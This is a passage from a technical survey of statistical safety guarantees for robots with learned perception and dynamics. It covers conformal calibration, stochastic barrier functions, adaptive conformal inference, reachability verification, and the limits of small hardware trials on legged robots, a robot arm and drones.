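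To guarantee 95% for the whole run with the union bound, the engineer needs α = 0.05/1,200, or about 0.00004. A finite bound then requires about 24,000 calibration examples. Assuming that errors at different instants are independent would reduce this number by less than 3%. Since instants from the same drive are not independent examples, the engineer needs about 24,000 drives.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) derives a product bound without assuming that safe steps are independent. The bound requires the filter's command at every safe state to satisfy the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − α over the next disturbance. From any safe state, the next step is then safe with at least that probability regardless of earlier steps, so H steps in a row are safe with probability at least (1 − α)^H. Marginal coverage does not meet this requirement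 because it holds only on average over states.

In one simulation, a four-legged robot walks for 20 steps along a path 1 m wide. With α = 0.1, the theory guarantees only that a run has at least a 12% chance of being safe, so up to 88% of runs could be expected to leave the path. Far fewer did in the 400 runs simulated with each version of the filter. The paper attributes the difference partly to limited knowledge of the disturbances and partly to checking each state separately instead of whole trajectories.

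### Exceeding the bound and hitting the wall

A large error invalidates the safety proof, but the robot may still have room to recover. Suppose the corridor robot's filter uses a time step of 0.05 s, γ = 0.05 per step and a margin of 5 mm. With an exact model, the robot stops 10 cm from the line. If a wheel then slips and moves the robot 20 mm towards the wall in one step, the error is four times the margin, but the robot is still 8 cm from the line. If later errors are close to zero and the robot can reverse, the filter backs it away, and it regains half the lost distance in about 0.7 s.

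With the main controller still pushing forward, the robot crosses the line only after six such slips in a row. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a slip, the probability of slipping on any given six steps would be 10⁻¹². But a 10 cm wet patch just before the line could cause all six slips within 0.3 s. The probability of a collision therefore depends on how large the errors are and whether they cluster, which per-step coverage doesn't measure.

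### Calibrating on longer runs

Scoring each calibration run by its largest error avoids the loss from adding up failure probabilities across steps. At α = 0.05, 19 one-minute runs are enough for a finite bound on the next one-minute run. The guarantee covers only those 60 seconds, and the risk still accumulates over repeated runs. If q covers exactly 95% of runs and the runs are independent, the bound holds throughout 20 runs with probability 36%, and throughout 100 runs with probability 0.6%. To guarantee 95% over 1,000 runs with the union bound, the engineer needs α = 0.00005 and at least 19,999 calibration runs.

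An engineer cannot treat an hour-long drive as 60 one-minute runs without further justification. The second minute starts wherever the first one ended, perhaps close to the wall and with warm motors, while the calibration runs may all have started at a charging dock. Calibrating on hour-long drives avoids this problem but takes at least 19 hours of driving. The margin also grows, because the largest error in an hour is usually larger than the largest error in a minute.

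### Barrier conditions on the expected next state

Instead of bounding every error, a controller can limit how far h falls on average. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, study systems whose next state is the model's prediction plus a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution, which may be unbounded. The function h must have an upper limit M, and the controller must satisfy, at every state,

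E[h(x(t+1)) | x(t)] ≥ (1 − γ)h(x(t)).

The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

1 − (h(x(0))/M)(1 − γ)^K.

The proof uses the quantity W(t) = M(1 − γ)^(−K) − (1 − γ)^(−t)h(x(t)). Up to step K, W is never negative because h is at most M, and the barrier condition keeps W from rising on average. If h becomes negative, W exceeds M(1 − γ)^(−K). By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process that does not rise on average exceeds a level λ with probability at most W(0)/λ. Setting λ = M(1 − γ)^(−K) gives the formula.

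The bound weakens quickly with time. With γ = 0.05, it exceeds 64% after 20 steps (one second at 20 steps a second), even if the robot starts with h at its maximum. Keeping it below 5% for 1,200 steps requires γ to be at most about 0.00004, so the controller may let h fall by only 0.004% per step on average.

The bound can also be far above the actual failure rate. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues, in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, trained a neural network to predict the distribution of a quadrotor's disturbances. In two-second simulated flights, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set was 82%, but only 11 of 100 runs left it. They explain that the disturbances were small for most of each flight, which the bound does not account for.

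Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, use Freedman's inequality instead, which needs no upper limit on h. It requires a limit b on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step and a limit σ² on the variance of h in one step. With s = (1 − γ)^K h(x(0))/b and v = Kσ²/b², the exit probability is at most

(v/(s + v))^(s+v) e^s.

Suppose the corridor robot waits 25 cm from the line, and vibration shifts it at each step by a random distance drawn uniformly from between −5 and 5 mm. Its expected position does not change, so γ = 0, s = 50 and v = 400. After 1,200 steps, the exit probability is at most 5%, and the actual value is about 1%. If h can be as large as 5 m, the bound from Ville's inequality is 95%. A worst-case calculation would have to allow for a drift of 6 m.

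These theorems require an expectation condition to hold at each state, and conformal bounds do not guarantee that it does. A bound on 99% of errors does not limit their mean, because the other 1% can be arbitrarily large. The engineer therefore has to know or learn the mean and spread of the disturbances, and the exit bound does not account for mistakes in that estimate.

### Adaptive conformal inference

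Errors may also change during a run in ways that no calibration set anticipated. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by updating the miscoverage level after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, η is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the latest score exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. The next bound is the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of past scores. As in Adaptive Conformal Filtering, the bound rises after an error and falls after a correct step. If the level α_{t+1} drops below zero, the bound becomes infinite and no error is possible, so the level rises again.

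For this reason the level always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the updates shows that, after T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + η)/(Tη).

This holds for every possible sequence of data. With α = α_1 = 0.01, η = 0.005 and T = 1,200, the formula gives a deviation of up to 0.17. Most of that allowance is for having too few errors, which is harmless. By the same argument, the number of errors is at most αT + (α_1 + η)/η, which is 15 in this example, compared with a target of 12.

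Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a 90% target. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the target, even for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis, when coverage with a fixed level did not. A forecaster can make up for a bad week with later forecasts, but later predictions cannot undo a robot's collision. If every 60-second run ended with a single fatal error, the error rate would be 1 in 1,200, well below the 1% target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over the data stream as a weaker guarantee.

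The update can leave a robot less protected when it reaches a difficult place. After 50 seconds without an error, the level in the example has risen from 0.01 to 0.06. If the robot then reaches a wet patch, 13 errors in a row can occur before the bound becomes infinite, although six slips were enough for the robot to cross the line in the earlier example. Even an infinite bound does not ensure safety. The method counts every step with an infinite bound as correct, but the filter then has no permitted command and the robot may still be sliding.

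Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that the standard update reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace err_t with err_t(1 + βc), where c is the cost of violating the safety constraint, from 0 to 1, and β sets the weight given to cost. With β = 10, an error that causes a violation of cost 0.5 lowers the level about six times as much as a harmless error. In their experiments, this reduced both the frequency and the average cost of violations compared with the standard update. Their guarantee bounds the long-run averages of both but does not ensure strict invariance. Such a guarantee suits a vehicle that sometimes drifts over a lane marking, but the correction comes too late if the first violation is a crash.

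### A barrier controller with an adaptive margin

In *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo apply this update to the barrier condition in a predictive controller. The controller usually plans eight steps ahead and tightens the condition at each planned step. The error of an eight-step prediction is not known until eight steps later, so the controller uses the errors of earlier predictions of the current state.

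They state that the probability of h being non-negative, averaged over H steps, is at least 1 − α − (α + η)/(Hη), where H is the planning horizon and η is the step size. With H = 8 and their α of 0.05, the last term exceeds 1/8 for any η, so the guarantee is always below 82.5%, and it is negative at η = 0.005. The guarantee approaches 95% only as H grows without limit, and an average of 95% would still permit 60 unsafe steps in a run of 1,200.

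The adaptive controller did much better in simulation than this guarantee. In one test, a single robot had to pass an obstacle while Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a random mixture of the two disturbed its motion. An ordinary barrier controller hit the obstacle in all three cases, and the adaptive controller never did. Zhou and colleagues also simulated teams of up to 30 robots with 20 random seeds, and six wheeled robots moving among three obstacles. They report that the adaptive controller avoided collisions in both settings, while the ordinary one did not.

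If 20 runs produce no collisions, the true collision rate can still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The tests also provide little evidence about adaptation, because the noise distribution never changed during a run. Choosing at random between Gaussian and uniform noise at every step is the same as drawing from one fixed distribution. A fixed conformal margin might have worked equally well, but the study did not include one.

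### Guarantees without a time limit

A robot whose risk of failure per step never drops below some fixed positive level will eventually fail. In an example from Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, a system has to stay between −1 and 1 while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs it at every step. Even the best command leaves a 32% chance of failure per step, so the chance of surviving ten steps is about 2%. More generally, unbounded noise like this eventually drives a system out of any bounded safe set, however good the controller is.

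A permanent guarantee is possible if the errors are bounded. If h never falls more than b below its expected value, and the expectation condition holds with a positive γ, then h never drops below −b/γ, provided it starts above that value. For errors of at most 20 mm and γ = 0.05, the corridor robot can cross the line by at most 40 cm, so the designer can move the line 40 cm further from the wall. The guarantee requires proof that no error exceeds 20 mm, which calibration data cannot provide.

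A verified recovery set, such as the safe region where Wabersich and Zeilinger's backup plans end, limits how long the statistical bound has to hold. The robot must be able to stay there without any learned component, for instance by standing still with the brakes on. If the robot takes ten seconds to get there and a rollout bound covers those ten seconds with probability 0.95, the robot is safe for all time with at least that probability as long as it stays there, but each time it leaves it takes a new risk.

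In principle, an engineer could also shrink α over time so that the failure probabilities add up to 5% over an infinite run. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the step number, step 1,200 requires about 47 million calibration examples.

A permanent guarantee is easier to get when only the choice of environment is random. If Dixit and colleagues' error bound holds at all the calibrated viewpoints in a room, it holds at those viewpoints on every later drive, provided the room does not change and the detector always gives the same output at the same viewpoint.

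## Joining statistical error bounds to formal proofs

A safety claim for a robot with learned components can combine a formal proof with statistical calibration. The proof shows that the robot is safe in every run where all errors stay within their bounds. Calibration shows that all errors in a new run stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − α, so the new run is safe with at least that probability.

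A barrier filter with a rollout bound is the simplest case, because its proof takes only a few lines. For a controller with a neural network, the proof may take days of computation. The proof still applies if a later calibration gives a smaller bound, but the engineer has to repeat it if the bound grows.

### Why the proof must cover the whole bounded set

Conformal prediction limits how often an error exceeds its bound, but it doesn't determine how errors are distributed below it. Suppose the bound on a distance error is 10 cm and the proof covers only errors up to 9 cm. Every run could contain an error of 9.5 cm without exceeding the bound, so the guaranteed probability of safety would be zero.

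The proof must also cover every sequence of errors within the bound. For example, a robot might overcorrect, so that each time step multiplies its deviation from the path by −0.8 and adds an error of up to 5 cm. If the robot starts on the path, a constant error of 5 cm never pushes the deviation above 5 cm, but 5 cm errors that alternate in sign push it towards 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 cm. Simulations with constant errors would miss this case, and simulations with random errors would rarely produce it. Worst-case reachability analysis covers it because it computes a set that contains the outcome of every permitted sequence.

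### State-dependent bounds in a reachability proof

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, apply this argument to a fixed controller that relies on a neural network for perception. They write the system as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), y(k) = g(x(k)) + v(k), u(k) = h(y(k)).

Here f is the known dynamics, h is the controller and g(x) is the quantity the network should estimate, such as the car's position. The perception error v stands for everything that is hard to model about the camera, the scene and the network, and it is the only term that needs a statistical bound.

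Like Suganda and Hu, they calibrate a separate bound η_i for each of M regions of the state space, using a run's largest error in the region as its score. If the bound for region i fails with probability at most α_i, and the α_i sum to α, then by the union bound all M bounds hold throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. An earlier version of Waite and colleagues' work set every α_i to α/M.

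A safety filter has to choose the region, and therefore the error bound, from an estimated state, whereas the proof considers all possible true states and can use the correct bound for each. Unlike a filter's bounds, these bounds are not used by the controller, so changing them does not change the robot's behaviour. The calibration runs use the same controller as deployment, which rules out policy-induced shift.

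A genetic algorithm chooses the regions. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts that divide the state space into boxes. In each of 100 generations it keeps the better half, then combines and randomly alters those to replace the rest. The loss to minimise is

Σ_i w_i η_i Σ γ^t,

where w_i is the number of recorded states in region i, the inner sum runs over the time steps t of those states, and γ is slightly below 1. This favours small bounds in frequently visited regions and early in the run, because an early error widens all later reachable sets. Geng and colleagues also let the algorithm choose the α_i. They use one part of the data to choose the regions and another to calibrate the bounds.

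### Taylor models and branch merging

The reachability tool, Verisig, represents each set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error. The polynomial records how quantities depend on each other, which plain intervals do not. If x lies between 1 and 2, subtracting the interval for 0.2x from the interval for x gives 0.6 to 1.8. A Taylor model computes 0.8x, which gives the correct range, 0.8 to 1.6. Over many time steps, the extra width from plain intervals would quickly make the sets useless.

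When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the tool must continue with a separate branch for each side. A controller that switches between full left and full right also creates branches. To limit the number of branches, Geng and colleagues group those whose sets have nearby midpoints and enclose each group in one Taylor model. Its polynomial is the average of the group's polynomials, and its interval is wide enough to contain every branch. Merging therefore keeps the proof valid but makes the sets larger.

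### Mountain car and racing car

In the first test problem, a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the exact velocity. Geng and colleagues generated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, half of them for testing, and set α = 0.05. The comparison method calibrates a bound for each time step, using weights optimised on separate runs. The table gives the widths of the reachable sets in units of position, and the valley is 1.8 units wide.

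| Bounds | Sum of widths | Largest width | Computing time | Runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96 h | 95.2% |
| 4 regions | 5.254 | 0.166 | 111 h | 95.2% |
| 7 regions | 4.362 | 0.114 | 283 h | 94.8% |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 h | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the largest set was about a third narrower than with time-based bounds, but the proof took almost six times as long. Optimising the α_i made little difference, since equal shares gave a sum of 4.360. The placement of the regions mattered more, since in the earlier version the largest width was 0.203 with seven regions of equal size and 0.115 with optimised regions.

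Waite and colleagues computed the sets for their comparison only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of the range used in calibration. Geng and colleagues report the same number and size of starting intervals, so their table probably has the same restriction. A bound that holds for 95% of runs across the full range guarantees only 75% coverage for a given fifth of them, because all the failures could fall in that fifth. Waite and colleagues also computed sets for the full range, but only for their best partition and the time-based method.

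The images were blurred, unlike those used to train the network, so the experiment shows that calibration can compensate for a badly trained network. It does not test a change between calibration and deployment, because the calibration images had the same blur.

In the second problem, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using 21 laser measurements. Its errors are largest near the corner. The proof covers 50 steps, or five seconds.

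| Bounds | Total area of sets | Closest distance to a wall | Computing time | Runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 2.596 m² | 16.6 cm | 226 h | 97.1% |
| 7 regions | 2.483 m² | 21.0 cm | 214 h | 97.5% |
| 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 h | 97.5% |
| Time-based, 200 runs for weights | 2.469 m² | 19.8 cm | 196 h | 94.6% |
| Time-based, 300 runs for weights | 2.479 m² | 20.0 cm | 198 h | 94.7% |

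Here the advantage is about 1 cm of clearance and less than 1% of area. The union bound over regions loses some precision, as seen in the 97.5% coverage. Geng and colleagues suggest optimising a joint score over the regions instead, as the time-based method does over time steps.

These results used at most 300 branches per step. Reducing the limit to 25 cut the time for nine regions from 213 to 49 hours, but the proven clearance fell from 21 to 9 cm. With a limit of 100, the proof took 109 hours and the clearance stayed at 21 cm. The proof assumes that the car's tyres never slip, so a claim about a real car would need a separate bound on the model error.

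### Shields for sets of possible states

For robots with discrete states and actions, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the error bound with a set of states. A calibrated classifier maps each image to a set that contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The shield permits only actions that are safe enough in every state in the set.

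The method starts with a probabilistic shield for an agent that always knows its state. The shield permits an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most λ. In the earlier corridor example with λ = 0.05, "forward" is permitted from cell 3 but not from cell 2. If the classifier returns both cells, the robot may only stay where it is.

Sometimes no action is safe for every state in the set. For example, a vehicle that may be at either edge of a taxiway might need to turn right in one case and left in the other. Scarbro and colleagues call this situation "stuck" and leave the response to the designer, who could have the vehicle stop or call an operator. The designer also needs a rule for an empty set, as with pose sets.

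Their global guarantee holds only if perception is perfect. Every permitted action leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most λ, so the agent stays safe for m steps with probability at least (1 − λ)^m. This assumes a safe start and at least one permitted action at every step. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 30 steps is only about 4%.

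For imperfect perception, they aim for a local guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen action has a risk of at most λ if the agent perceives perfectly from then on. They do not prove this, because the calibration images do not come from the states the shielded agent visits. They propose recalibrating repeatedly with the shield running, but leave this to future work.

An engineer could obtain a global guarantee by calibrating on whole runs of the final shielded agent. If all the sets in a new run contain the true state with probability at least 1 − α, the probability of an unsafe run is at most

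α + 1 − (1 − λ)^m,

under the same assumptions about the start and the permitted actions. For α = 0.05, λ = 0.001 and m = 30, this is about 0.08.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated TurtleBot that stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The state combines five lateral positions with three headings, and the robot can go left, right or straight. They collected 5,500 images and used 825 of them for calibration. They used PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, to calculate the probabilities of failing and of getting stuck in runs of up to 30 steps.

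The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure compared with a shield that used only the classifier's top prediction. At 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets were so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs. Part of the reduction in failures at these levels came from runs that ended early.

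### Markov models of perception errors

PRISM needs a probability for each possible perception result. Scarbro and colleagues estimated these from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often test images from each true state gave each result. They had 825 test images for 15 states, or about 55 per state. A result with a true probability of 1% has a more than 50% chance of never appearing in 55 images, in which case the model assigns it zero probability.

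*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate matrix for each environment condition. Its taxiing network, TaxiNet, estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would give 73%, which far overstates the network's accuracy on a dark taxiway. In each condition, the matrix, the controller and the dynamics define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

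Watson and colleagues summarise a stretch of driving in one condition by a matrix A and a vector b. For each starting state, A gives the probability of ending in each safe state, and b gives the probability of failure. If a stretch with summary (A₁, b₁) is followed by one with summary (A₂, b₂), the combined summary is (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂). An engineer can therefore analyse each condition once and combine the results for a long route. They also derive rules that bound the failure probability when the order of conditions is unknown.

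Their model uses the estimated probabilities as if they were exact. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces each estimate with a confidence interval. The result is an interval Markov decision process in which each state pairs a true state with an estimated one. The engineer calculates the highest failure probability that any values in the intervals could produce. As before, the argument combines a proof that covers all values in the intervals with a statistical guarantee that the true values lie within them.

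Suppose the corridor robot waits in cell 1, next to the forbidden strip. In 2 of 500 images from this cell, the network reports cell 3, which would make the robot drive into the strip. At the observed error rate of 0.4%, the probability of a violation within 30 steps is 11%. It rises to 35% at an error rate of 1.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

All the intervals must hold simultaneously. A model with 15 true and 15 estimated states has 225 intervals, so to keep the total error probability within 0.05, the union bound allows each interval an error probability of 0.05/225. At that level, even a result that never occurred in 55 images could have a probability as high as 14%. Bounds on the dynamics can also add uncertain transitions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that an abstraction based on Lipschitz constants may include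 transitions that never occurred in the data.

Markov models can account for harmless perception errors, whereas under a conformal claim, every run that exceeds the bound counts as a possible failure. However, Markov models assume that the probability of an error depends only on the modelled state. This assumption can fail when a robot waits in one place, because it sees nearly the same image 30 times and may misread all of them or none. Conformal scores for whole runs allow any dependence between the steps within a run.

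### Adding up the failure probabilities

A complete claim usually needs several bounds. Suppose the corridor robot has to stop half a metre from a parked cart. Its drift stays within 0.05 m/s in all but 2% of runs, its position estimate within 0.10 m in all but 3%, and the detected front of the cart within 0.15 m in all but 5%. If d̂ is the estimated distance to the cart and γ = 1 per second, the filter requires

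u ≤ (d̂ − 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.5) − 0.05.

The robot therefore stops at an estimated distance of 0.80 m. If all three bounds hold, the true distance never falls below 0.5 m. The probability that at least one fails is at most 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.10, so the run is safe with probability at least 0.90.

This sum needs no assumption about how the failures are related. If they were independent, all three bounds would hold with probability 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.903, so assuming independence would only lower the failure probability from 0.10 to about 0.097. A common cause, such as darkness, may make several bounds fail in the same runs. If the failures overlapped completely, the probability that at least one bound fails would be only 0.05. The sum is exact if no two bounds fail in the same run.

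All three probabilities must refer to the next run, so a detector's failure rate per image cannot serve as its share of the sum.

One joint score, calibrated at α = 0.10, can replace the sum. As with the steps of a plan, the score is the largest error in the run after each kind of error is divided by its typical size. With 200 runs, separate calibration leaves three, five and nine scores above their bounds, and these may come from between 9 and 17 runs. Joint calibration leaves 19 runs above its bound, so the bound can be much smaller when the largest errors occur together. Joint calibration requires runs that record all three errors, whereas separate bounds can come from different experiments.

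### Confidence in the calibration sets

The figure of 0.90 is an average over possible calibration sets. For the bounds actually installed, the engineer can require each of the three coverage levels to hold with confidence 0.99, so by the union bound all three hold with confidence at least 0.97. The engineer can then claim, with 97% confidence over the calibration data, that the next run is safe with probability at least 0.90. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.873, but this single figure doesn't show that unlucky calibration data would affect every robot with these bounds.

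The number of runs needed depends heavily on the method of calculation. For the drift bound, with α = 0.02 and confidence 0.99, Hoeffding's correction requires about 5,900 runs. A second formula in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, intended for small α, reduces this to about 1,300. The exact calculation with the Beta distribution requires 228.

An engineer may also try several partitions or scores and keep the one with the smallest reachable sets, which favours bounds that happen to be too small. If 12 candidates use the same calibration runs, an overall confidence of 0.99 requires an error probability of 0.01/12 for each. Alternatively, the engineer can check the chosen bounds on new runs. In the mountain-car problem, the bounds for seven regions with equal shares held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, which implies a true coverage of at least 94% with 95% confidence.

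### Errors outside the claim

The claim covers errors that enter the scores, at the rates seen in calibration. The table lists common sources of error that the claim may not cover.

| Source | Condition for including it | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| New object types | They appear, with labels, as often in calibration as in deployment | A new warehouse has forklifts with raised forks |
| Delays | The score uses the true state at the moment the command takes effect | At 1.5 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s adds 30 cm |
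| Sensor faults | The engineer keeps runs with faults in the calibration data | A dirty lens hides part of the image |
| Wrong ground truth | The reference error has a known limit, which the engineer adds to the score | The estimator and the reference use the same faulty map |
| Software errors | Calibration uses the final perception code, and separate checks cover the filter and the proof tool | The filter adds a margin instead of subtracting it |
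| Wrong safety specification | None | The half-metre limit applies to the robot's centre instead of its front |

An engineer can add some of these to the probability sum. If maintenance records show that a sensor fails in at most 1% of runs, and the engineer assumes all of those runs are unsafe, the total rises from 0.10 to 0.11. This figure depends on the records being representative of future use.

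There is usually no comparable rate for software errors, because the same mistake may affect every run. Verifying the code can rule out some of these errors, but only relative to a specification, which may be wrong. For example, if the front of the corridor robot is 20 cm ahead of its centre and h measures the distance from the centre, the robot can stop with its front 30 cm from the wall in every run, even though the proof is correct and every error stays within its bound.

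## Tests on real robots

Physical trials expose a robot to delays, sensor faults and software errors that a formal safety claim may not cover. These trials are slow, and many calibrated controllers have run only in simulation. They include Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' quadrotor controller and Geng and colleagues' controller for a racing car modeled on a real one-tenth-scale platform. Researchers have run physical tests of conformal thresholds and margins on a four-legged robot, a robot arm and drones.

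### What a few dozen runs can confirm

If a robot completes n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate p compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This limit is about 63% for 3 runs and 9.5% for 30. Confirming a rate below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

Repeated runs under the same conditions may provide less evidence than runs under different conditions. If a drone flies each of six routes five times, and its safety depends only on the route, the 30 flights give six independent results. If none of the flights fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

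Small trials also make it hard to compare controllers. *ORN-CBF* (2025) tests learned barrier filters, without conformal bounds, on a ground robot in ten random obstacle layouts per method. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the best planner without a filter succeeded in seven of the ten. Even a filter that succeeded in all ten would not be clearly better, because if both had the same success rate, chance alone would produce such a gap in the filter's favour about 10% of the time.

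### A four-legged robot among chairs

Dixit and colleagues tested their calibrated maps on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They calibrated the margin by which the robot enlarges each detected 3D box. Calibration on 400 simulated rooms gave a margin of 73 cm on every side, with a guarantee that the robot would be safe in at least 85% of new rooms. The baseline's conformal margin, calibrated on average over viewpoints, was only 2 cm.

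Both methods ran once in each of 30 chair layouts in an 8 m by 8 m room. The robot could move at up to 0.8 m/s and had 60 seconds to come within a metre of its goal. With the larger margin, it was safe in 27 of 30 runs. The baseline robot hit a chair in half of its runs, and its map marked occupied space as free in all of them.

Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. Even if all three of the calibrated robot's failures occurred in layouts where the baseline was safe, two equally safe methods would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

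The evidence for the 85% guarantee is weaker. Three failures in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. The trial would have confirmed the guarantee at 95% confidence only if the robot had failed at most once. A robot with a true failure rate of 10% would pass that test only 18% of the time, and raising this chance to 80% would take roughly 280 layouts. The trial was also unlikely to disprove the guarantee, since that would have required at least nine failures.

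Despite the large margin, successful runs had path lengths comparable to the baseline's. But the layouts had room for the margin, since the narrowest passages were about 1.8 m wide and left the robot about 0.4 m of free space. If the detector located two chairs exactly, the margin would block any gap between them narrower than about 1.5 m.

### A robot arm playing Jenga

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a filter on a Franka arm that pulls a block from a Jenga tower and places it on top. The filter predicts the outcome of each command with a world model trained on 720 recorded attempts, 90 of which ended in failure. The world model may wrongly predict a harmless outcome for a movement unlike any in its training data. To detect this, the researchers trained five networks to predict the world model's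 next internal state and measured how much their predictions differ. The filter treats a difference above a threshold as a failure that it must avoid, like a collapsing tower. Reachability analysis then gives a safety value and a backup policy.

Seo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 30 further attempts with the real arm. An attempt's score is the 90% quantile of its disagreement values, and the threshold is the 28th smallest score. In a new attempt of the same kind, the probability is at least 0.9 that disagreement stays below the threshold in at least 90% of the steps. This limits false alarms on familiar movements, but not how often dangerous movements go undetected. They therefore claim a statistical guarantee only for this component of the filter.

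For the main hardware comparison, they replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with their filter, compared with 82% with a similar filter that did not account for the world model's uncertainty. Their filter also overrode more commands, 19% compared with 8%.

Four failures in 50 replays are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 17% for command sequences of this kind. The rate could be different for a human player, who would react to the filter. The commands in a replay are fixed, so once the filter has moved the gripper off course, the remaining commands may miss the tower altogether, which makes a collapse less likely.

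Replaying failed attempts also cannot show how often the filter stops a player from finishing. A simulated task, in which the arm removes the middle block from a stack of three, gives some indication. Over 1,000 starts, the filter reduced failures from 41% to 20% and raised successes from 58% to 72%, but attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

### A drone that learns unsafe regions from human labels

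Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate a region of states instead of an error. A person watches simulated flights and stops a flight when it starts to look unsafe. The method builds a region around the states where the person stopped a flight, using safe flights to limit its extent. If a future flight becomes unsafe, its first unsafe state lies in this region with probability at least 1 − ε. The flagged states both define and calibrate the region, so the method needs no separate calibration set.

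With a model-error bound, the engineer decides which states are safe and calibrates how far the robot's motion can differ from the prediction. Here the person decides which states are unsafe, and ε limits how often the region misses a state the person would flag. The region does not limit how far the drone can drift from its plan, so it cannot supply the margin r in a barrier condition.

The probability ε also applies only to flights that become unsafe. In a newer version of *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, one author reviewed 100 simulated flights and flagged 52 as unsafe, for instance because the drone flew through a ladder. With ε = 0.096, about 5% of all flights would become unsafe without a warning. When the planned path enters the region, the drone switches to a backup controller that steers towards a recorded safe flight. The whole system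 therefore has a 5% failure rate only if the backup always works, and Feldman and colleagues call it a heuristic guarantee.

The modified controller flew a real drone 30 times, five times on each of six routes. The drone avoided some of the behaviour that the reviewer had flagged, for instance by flying higher over a table and not going through the ladder. However, it occasionally entered the suspect region, which the controller had avoided in simulation. In one flight it started towards the middle of the ladder and then turned away.

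The study compares these flights only with simulated flights of the original controller. It therefore does not measure how much the new controller reduced unsafe behaviour on the real drone. The paper also does not report how many real flights the reviewer would have stopped, so the trial does not test the 5% figure.

### A drone that calibrates its model in the wind

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) calibrate a bound on model error during flight. Their 38 g quadrotor flies a figure of eight near two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. A neural network learns the dynamics that the standard model omits, including the effect of the wind. Weighted conformal prediction bounds the network's error using data from about the last second of flight, with a target coverage of 90%. A barrier filter uses this bound as its margin.

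Pan and colleagues show the drone keeping a safe distance from both obstacles. The 90% target applies to single instants, not to a whole flight, and coverage can fall below it when the wind or the model changes.

The drone cannot measure the true disturbance, so the paper offers two ways to calibrate without it. The first estimates the disturbance from successive states, which is valid only if that estimate is accurate. The second calibrates the error q of the predicted next state and converts it into a disturbance bound of

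(L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q.

L_t and L_h bound how fast the true and learned disturbances vary with the state, and l_t and l_h bound how fast the true and predicted states change.

The formula's margin depends on the unit of time, because the proof adds up the error over one unit while q comes from a single sampling interval. Suppose the wind adds a constant 1 m/s² that the network does not predict, and the interval is 10 ms. Then q is about 0.01 m/s and both L constants are zero. With time in seconds, the formula gives a margin of 0.02 m/s², which is 50 times too small. If the engineer counts time in sampling intervals and converts the result back to seconds, the margin is 2 m/s², which covers the error.

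### From simulated calibration to real rooms

The arm and the wind-tested drone use calibration data from the real robot. Dixit and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues calibrated in simulation, so their guarantees apply to the real robot only if simulated and real scores have the same distribution.

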